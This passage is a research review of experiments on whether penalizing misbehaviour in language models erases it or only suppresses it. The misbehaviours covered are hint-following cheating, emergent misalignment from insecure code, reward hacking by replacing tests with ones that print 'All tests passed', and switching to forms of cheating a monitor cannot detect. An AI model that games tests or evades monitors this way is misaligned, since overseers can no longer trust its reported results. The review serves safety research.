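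A stronger test would reduce the same behaviour to the same rate in two copies of a model, using on-policy penalties in one and gradient ascent on saved outputs in the other. Both copies and a control that never learned the behaviour would then get the same further training. He and colleagues retrain models on both examples of the original misbehaviour and unrelated reasoning problems, and both would be useful here. If on-policy penalties only suppress the behaviour, it should return much faster than the control learns it, and probably at least as fast as after gradient ascent. If varied wording and rewarded alternatives help to erase it, the penalized model should relearn it more slowly than the gradient-ascent model, and in the best case no faster than the control.

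To test whether rewarding good outputs matters, one could train two models with the same number and size of penalties, and add the rewards for only one of them. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the model trained only on penalties should keep more of its other abilities for a few hundred steps and then begin to lose them.

Another test is to try the model on prompts unlike those in training. An on-policy penalty acts only on outputs that the training prompts elicit, so a behaviour that has fallen to 0.1% on those prompts could remain common in another language, in a longer conversation or in a different kind of task. If the penalties had erased what produces the behaviour, its rate would fall in these other settings too.

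## Experiments that penalize a behaviour and test whether it returns

He and colleagues compared gradient ascent with on-policy penalties on the same misbehaviour. They deliberately trained models to misbehave (researchers call these model organisms), suppressed the misbehaviour with several methods, and then trained the models further to see whether it returned.

### A model that follows planted hints

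The first organism cheats on multiple-choice exams. To train it, He and colleagues took 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question, and added a hint naming a wrong option to 80% of them. One kind of hint presents option E as a Stanford professor's choice, while others imitate grading code, question metadata or a system note. The training solutions contain normal reasoning, mention the hint partway through, and end with the hinted answer.

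The experiment measured cheating on 200 new questions, each asked with and without a hint. Among the questions the model got right without the hint, the cheating rate is the share on which it switched to the planted answer when the hint was there.

They then tried to repair the model organism with 1,000 other questions that contained hints. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained it on honest solutions. Gradient ascent raised the loss on 500 cheating solutions and was combined with ordinary training on questions without hints. GRPO sampled four answers to each question and gave a reward of 1 for the right answer, −1 for the planted one and −0.2 for any other.

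The researchers' own method, PEARL, addresses a weakness of on-policy training, which hardly ever penalizes a behaviour once it has become rare. PEARL takes saved cheating solutions from the model organism, cuts each one off at a random point, and has the model continue from there. The reward and the update apply only to the continuation, so the model practises returning to honest reasoning after it has begun to cheat. PEARL mixes training from these starts with ordinary GRPO.

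The table gives three percentages for each model: accuracy without a hint, accuracy with a hint, and the cheating rate. GPT-OSS-20B has about 20 billion weights and Qwen3-4B about four billion.

| Stage or method | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5 / 43.0 / 26.1 | 53.8 / 42.9 / 19.8 |
| Organism | 45.5 / 14.0 / 70.3 | 46.8 / 9.7 / 71.9 |
| SFT | 57.2 / 51.1 / 5.9 | 47.4 / 45.6 / 3.9 |
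| Gradient ascent | 56.8 / 31.8 / 44.7 | 39.5 / 0.7 / 0.6 |
| GRPO | 56.1 / 50.8 / 6.6 | 25.1 / 1.3 / 74.8 |
| GRPO after SFT | 56.0 / 48.6 / 7.2 | 40.8 / 41.6 / 1.3 |
| PEARL | 58.7 / 55.4 / 2.0 | 49.7 / 48.1 / 1.6 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, gradient ascent left far more cheating than the other methods. This is weak evidence against ascent, because its learning rate was a tenth of GRPO's and the training on questions without hints had five times the weight of the ascent term. A stronger setting might have reduced cheating further. On Qwen3-4B, ascent brought cheating down to 0.6%. The model stopped giving the planted answer, but it then answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly.

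GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B in a different way. Cheating stayed at 74.8%, and accuracy without hints fell by almost half. He and colleagues attribute the failure to too little contrast between the sampled answers. The reward for other wrong answers may have made it worse. If three answers in a group are the planted one and the fourth is a different wrong answer, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and −0.2, and the fourth answer's advantage is √3. A correct answer in its place would have had the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The model could therefore learn to give arbitrary wrong answers. PEARL leaves such answers out of training for this reason. One pass of SFT before GRPO also prevented the collapse, though accuracy without hints was still 13 points below the original model's.

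He and colleagues also checked whether the model had changed only its final answer while still reasoning towards the planted one. On 30 questions with hints, a second model judged which option the reasoning pointed to. Among the organism's correct final answers, 33% followed reasoning that pointed to the planted option, compared with at most 7% after any of the repairs.

### How much cheating returned

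To test durability, they retrained each repaired model on the cheating examples that had created the organism. They separately trained the repaired models on 6,000 maths and programming solutions unrelated to hints. The table gives cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B in per cent.

| Method | Before retraining | 500 cheating examples | 2,000 cheating examples | 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
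| SFT | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

Cheating returned to almost the same extent after SFT and GRPO. SFT had trained the model only on good answers, without penalizing anything, so the penalties in GRPO made cheating neither less nor more likely to return.

PEARL did better, but part of its advantage may come from having more samples. It drew up to twelve answers per question, compared with four for GRPO. When He and colleagues doubled GRPO's group size to eight, cheating after 2,000 examples was "over 20%", which may be close to PEARL's 21.8%. They compared the methods using equal numbers of samples only on their second organism. On Qwen3-4B, however, PEARL only matched SFT after 500 cheating examples, at about 7.5%, and did worse than SFT after 2,000.

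The increases after unrelated training are small in absolute terms. About 111 of the 200 questions counted towards GRPO's rate, so the rise from 6.6% to 12.4% means the model cheated on about 14 questions instead of seven. Averaging over three runs makes this more reliable than a single test. Even so, the original GPT-OSS-20B scored 26.1% in one part of the study and 32.6% in another, so two measurements of what should be the same model can differ by a few points.

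The Qwen3-4B results are a better reason for caution. After GRPO had collapsed and left cheating at 74.8%, the same unrelated training cut it to 5.2% and raised accuracy without hints from 25.1% to 50.8%. The models repaired with SFT and PEARL ended at 4.5% and 4.0%. If the repairs had only suppressed an intact habit, and any further training removed that suppression, the rates should have risen towards the organism's 71.9%. Instead, the reasoning data brought all three models to about the same low rate. Interpreting the rise on GPT-OSS-20B would require giving the original model the same unrelated training, and He and colleagues don't report that test.

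### Was the return faster than first learning?

If cheating returned faster than it first appeared, that would suggest the repaired model had kept something from its earlier training. Training on the same 2,000 examples raised the cheating rate from 26.1% to 70.3% in the original GPT-OSS-20B and from 6.6% to 36.3% in the GRPO model. But the first run made three passes over the examples in batches of 32, or about 188 updates, while retraining made one pass in batches of 128, or about 16 updates.

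Cheating rose about eight times as fast per update in retraining as in the first run, but only about twice as fast per example shown to the model. Neither comparison is fair, because the first run was not scored at 16 updates or after one pass through the data, and it may have made most of its progress early. He and colleagues started both runs at the same learning rate but did not retrain the original model under the new conditions. Their results therefore don't show whether the cheating returned faster than the model first learned it.

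The original model is also a poor stand-in for a model that never learned the behaviour, because it already followed over a quarter of the misleading hints. After 500 cheating examples, every repaired model still cheated less than the original model. After 2,000, the model repaired with GRPO cheated ten points more than the original, while the one repaired with PEARL still cheated less. Some of the return may therefore come from the model's tendency to trust hints, which it had before anyone trained it to cheat. A better experiment would use a behaviour that the original model never shows.

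### Insecure code and a useful comparison

The second organism comes closer to that. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code without warning the user can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 such coding tasks. In one example, a user says they are bored and the model suggests taking expired medication. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers to eight open-ended questions, and 29.5% counted as misaligned.

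No particular hint triggers this behaviour, so the repairs used 500 general safety prompts. SFT trained the model on good answers to those prompts, and GRPO rewarded answers that GPT-4o-mini graded as well-aligned. He et al. then trained the models on insecure code again. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Starting model | Before | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
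|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5 | 13.3 | 19.1 | 26.5 |
| SFT | 3.8 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 14.1 |
| Gradient ascent on harmful answers | 32.1 | 12.7 | 14.2 | 23.1 |
| GRPO after SFT | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| PEARL after SFT | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Unlike the cheating experiment, this one includes the original model as a comparison. The study labels it "Base" here and "Base organism" elsewhere, but its starting rate of 1.5% is too low for it to be the organism. The original model had not been trained on the insecure code, yet it became misaligned much faster than the models that had learned the behaviour and then lost it. After 2,000 examples, its misalignment rate was three times that of the GRPO model.

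If GRPO had left the tendency intact and only suppressed it in an easily reversed way, the repaired model should have relapsed faster than the original model learned. Its slower relapse doesn't prove erasure either, because the repaired model had received safety training that the original had not. That training could make any model harder to corrupt, whatever remained from the first round of insecure code. Researchers could test this by giving the original model the same GRPO training on safety prompts and then training it on insecure code. If it became misaligned as slowly as the repaired model, the first round of insecure code would not have detectably sped up the repaired model's relapse.

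Gradient ascent on the organism's own harmful answers slightly raised its misalignment rate, from 29.5% to 32.1%. Training on 2,000 examples of insecure code then lowered the rate to 12.7%. More harmful training is unlikely to reduce misalignment, so something similar to the cheating experiment probably happened here. He and colleagues note that in that experiment, ascent made the model's answers incoherent and retraining restored them.

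PEARL's advantage is clearer on this organism. Without SFT first, and with 24 samples per prompt for both methods, the rate after 18,000 examples was 1.5% for GRPO and 0.12% for PEARL. The exact rates depend on the grader. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the grader, the model given SFT and then GRPO reached 13.3% instead of 6.3%, although PEARL still relapsed least. The ranking was much the same on 48 other questions. Unrelated reasoning problems did not bring this misbehaviour back after any of the main repairs.

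### Places where the training did not reach

A low rate of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions may also mean that the model has learned to behave well only on questions of that kind. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, then asked it the same eight questions. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they told the model to write each answer inside a Python code template, which resembled the insecure training data, the rate was 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, the rate was at most 2.1% without the template and 43.3% with it.

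They also trained models first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models again did well on standard questions but misbehaved, without any retraining, when a prompt contained coding cues.

These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, with no penalties. But the same problem could affect He and colleagues' insecure-code results, since their main test uses the eight questions without a coding template. Testing their repaired models with the template would take little extra work.

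*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) describes a case closer to reinforcement learning. After their model became misaligned by learning to exploit flaws in its reward, the researchers gave it safety training on chat-style prompts, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model then behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, in which a model works through a job over many steps. Dubiński and colleagues treat this as another example of conditional misalignment. The result fits the prediction that on-policy training mainly changes the behaviour that the training prompts elicit. The safety training had not erased the misalignment, though it may never have acted on the form that appears in agentic tasks.

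Even the position of a hint can matter. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to give the same answer with and without a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B". One of the four methods they compared uses reinforcement learning, rewarding sampled answers so that the model picks the suggested letter about as often with the suggestion as without it.

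In training, the suggestion always came before the question. All four methods worked well when it stayed there in testing, but most had much less effect when it came after the answer options. The reinforcement-learning method held up best on Llama, where moving the suggestion to just after the options shrank its reduction in suggestion-following by about 23 percentage points. On Gemma it looked equally robust only because the model had developed a preference for answer D, which made it appear to resist suggestions of any other letter. By a stricter count, the method removed 18% of harmful suggestion-following when the suggestion came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end of the prompt. He et al. put their hints before the question in both training and testing, so their cheating rates may also be lower than they would be with hints elsewhere.

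The trained models' willingness to follow correct suggestions had also fallen, by about as much as their willingness to follow wrong ones. They had learned to give all suggestions less weight without learning to tell which were correct.

Gupta and colleagues also examined a few attention heads, the components that move information between words. Earlier work had found that these heads carry a suggestion to the answer and already exist after pretraining. Resetting them to the values they had without the suggestion corrected 60–91% of the mistakes that suggestions still caused after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had therefore not stopped these heads from carrying the suggestion in those cases. The experiment provides less evidence about suggestions that the models had learned to resist, because it tests only the errors that remained.

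### Toxic text and the weights behind it

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2's weights directly. The researchers first found vectors in the model's feed-forward layers that promote toxic words. They then trained the model with Direct Preference Optimization, using toxic text as the rejected responses.

After training, the model wrote less toxic text, but these vectors had hardly changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors could still produce toxic text if something activated them. The researchers concluded that many tiny changes elsewhere had together led the model to avoid using them.

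This is more direct evidence of retention than a relapse would be, because the researchers could identify the surviving weights and what they do. A later study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), found that those weights explain only part of the result. Researchers gave the toxic neurons in each original model their post-training activity and left the other neurons unchanged. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the effect came from other neurons, and the survival of the toxic vectors doesn't show what happened in those neurons. Both studies also concern training on pairs of responses, where every rejected response comes with a preferred one.

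Suppression might also become erasure if training continues long enough. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on a version of the grammar with some rules deleted. The deleted rules stopped appearing in the data but were not penalized. The researchers then retrained the networks on the full grammar, starting from different points in the fine-tuning.

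At intermediate points in fine-tuning, the networks relearned most of the suppressed rules much faster than a randomly initialized network learned them, but this advantage disappeared after much longer fine-tuning. The random network is an imperfect control because it also had to learn the rules that the fine-tuned networks had kept. Longer fine-tuning also made the suppressed rules steadily less probable, so some of the extra relearning time was spent reversing that decline. Still, the result suggests that a relapse test soon after suppression may not predict the outcome of a much longer run. The GRPO training that He and colleagues ran on the hint organism lasted only 60 steps.

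### When the reward returns

A behaviour can also return during reinforcement learning, without anyone showing the model new examples. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. A program that ran earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned another 3. The models could also rewrite the test function, although no prompt suggested it.

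In all five runs of each model, training went through three phases:

1. For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests. They usually failed, because they wrote new test cases that their own programs couldn't pass.
2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
3. They then returned to rewriting the tests, but now replaced them with a line that simply printed a message such as "All tests passed". This earned full reward and soon took over.

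The runs included no explicit penalty. A failed rewrite earned 0.5 points, so GRPO gave it a negative advantage whenever its group's average reward was higher. The rebound depended on how much reward the models could earn without cheating. Phi-4-mini kept solving easy and medium problems and never went back to cheating, but the weaker Llama model went back to it even on these problems. Cheating returned sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and sooner still with a lower limit.

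The models probably kept the ability to cheat throughout the honest phase, since replacing a test with a print statement takes only basic programming. But the rebound is poor evidence for this. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns more reward, so even a model that had completely lost a trick would adopt it again after producing it by chance a few times. When the models resumed cheating, they also used a different and better trick than the one they had abandoned. If they had kept the ability, they should have taken up cheating faster than a comparable model that had never tried it, but Wu and Tang did not run that comparison.

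To measure how models represent shortcuts, the researchers also wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker planned to take a shortcut, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem. They averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between the paired sentences to get a "shortcut direction". This direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the original model and the models after reinforcement learning, as did the directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

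These figures don't show that a cheating strategy survived suppression, because the similarity was just as high in models trained without access to the tests, and Wu and Tang don't describe a measurement from the honest phase. A model needs the general concept of a shortcut to understand ordinary text, so the concept should survive even if the model forgets how to rewrite a test.

Wu and Tang then used the shortcut direction to penalize cheating. If z measures how far an output's shortcut score is above the average for its group, they multiply the output's reward by

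1 − α · σ(z)

where σ(z) is the logistic function, which lies between 0.5 and 1 when z is positive. Outputs with below-average scores keep their full reward. (The paper takes the score from the last token of the prompt, which every output in a group shares. Taken literally, that would penalize nothing, so the score presumably came from the outputs.)

With α = 1, a successful cheat with z = 1 still earns 0.94 of its 3.5 points, more than a failed honest attempt. With α = 2, it earns −1.6. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's cheating rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when α rose from 1 to 2, and then levelled off. Llama still cheated in 15.1% of cases with α = 2. Wu and Tang did not remove the penalty to see how quickly the cheating would return.

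### When a different form of cheating appears

A penalty works only on behaviour the monitor can detect. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle in which the model must reach a target using each given number exactly once. The model returns both its solution and the function that tests it, so it can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes or by deleting the check that each number appears only once.

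The monitor flagged every test that always passes and no other form of cheating. Without a penalty, the model used such tests in most of its outputs. With a penalty, these tests disappeared, but the model deleted the number check in about 26% of outputs, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought the model no longer cheated.

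The team saw the same thing in small artificial tasks. In one, a very small model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned extra reward for using words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detected only "actually". When detected words were penalized, the model learned to say "indeed" every time.

This substitution doesn't show that the model still knew how to write a test that always passes. Even if the penalty had completely erased that knowledge, deleting the number check would still have earned full reward, so training would have reinforced it. The model also didn't need a hidden memory of deleting the check, because it already did so in 1.6% of outputs at the start, which is about 16 examples to reward in a batch of a thousand.

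The penalty also applied from the start of reinforcement learning, when only 2% of outputs contained an always-passing test. It mostly prevented a habit from forming, whereas He and colleagues tried to remove an existing one. The effect carried over to another set of programming problems, HumanEval, where the penalized model wrote always-passing tests in about 0.5% of outputs, the same as before reinforcement learning. A model trained without the penalty wrote them in 26.3% of outputs. To test whether the penalty had removed the knowledge, Ward and colleagues could have dropped the penalty and measured how soon always-passing tests appeared, compared with a model starting from scratch.

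### Putting the behaviour where it can be deleted

Ward and colleagues' alternative lets the model learn to cheat but controls which weights learn it. They freeze the original model and add two small groups of neurons, the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to every layer. The model uses both to produce outputs. If the monitor flags an output, training updates only the forget adapter and doubles the gradient to make up for the update that the retain adapter misses. Otherwise, training updates both adapters. At the end, the developers delete the forget adapter.

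The monitor never changes the reward, even for cheating it flags, so the model gains nothing by switching to a form of cheating the monitor can't detect. During the same run, the model also trains on separate programming problems that don't allow cheating, with only the retain adapter active, so that it still works after the deletion.

Before deletion, the trained model used always-passing tests in up to 38% of its outputs. After deletion, it cheated in any form in 1.6% of outputs, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the original model when cheating was impossible. In a control run, both adapters learned from every output, and deleting one of them left the model cheating in about 22% of outputs. Deleting weights therefore worked only when training had first concentrated the cheating in them.

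The deletion also reduced a kind of cheating that had not appeared in training. On LeetCode programming problems, the model with both adapters often wrote the expected test answers directly into its program, and it cheated in 39.6% of outputs overall. After deletion the rate fell to 9.9%, close to the original model's 11.5%.

The method is limited when cheating takes over completely during training, because the model then never practises the real task. Outputs that the monitor misses also update the retain adapter, so some of the cheating can end up there. One of the small tasks rewarded the same extra words in answers to addition problems. In that task, swapping which words the monitor could detect left the model cheating about 60% of the time.

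Unlike lowering an output's probability, deleting the forget adapter removes any information that training stored only there, because the deleted weights cannot be recovered from the model. But the frozen original model still has whatever made it cheat in 4.7% of outputs, and the retain adapter may hold traces from outputs the monitor missed. Ward and colleagues did not test how quickly cheating returns after deletion. They could add a fresh adapter to both the finished model and the original, reward cheating again, and compare how fast each model learns it.
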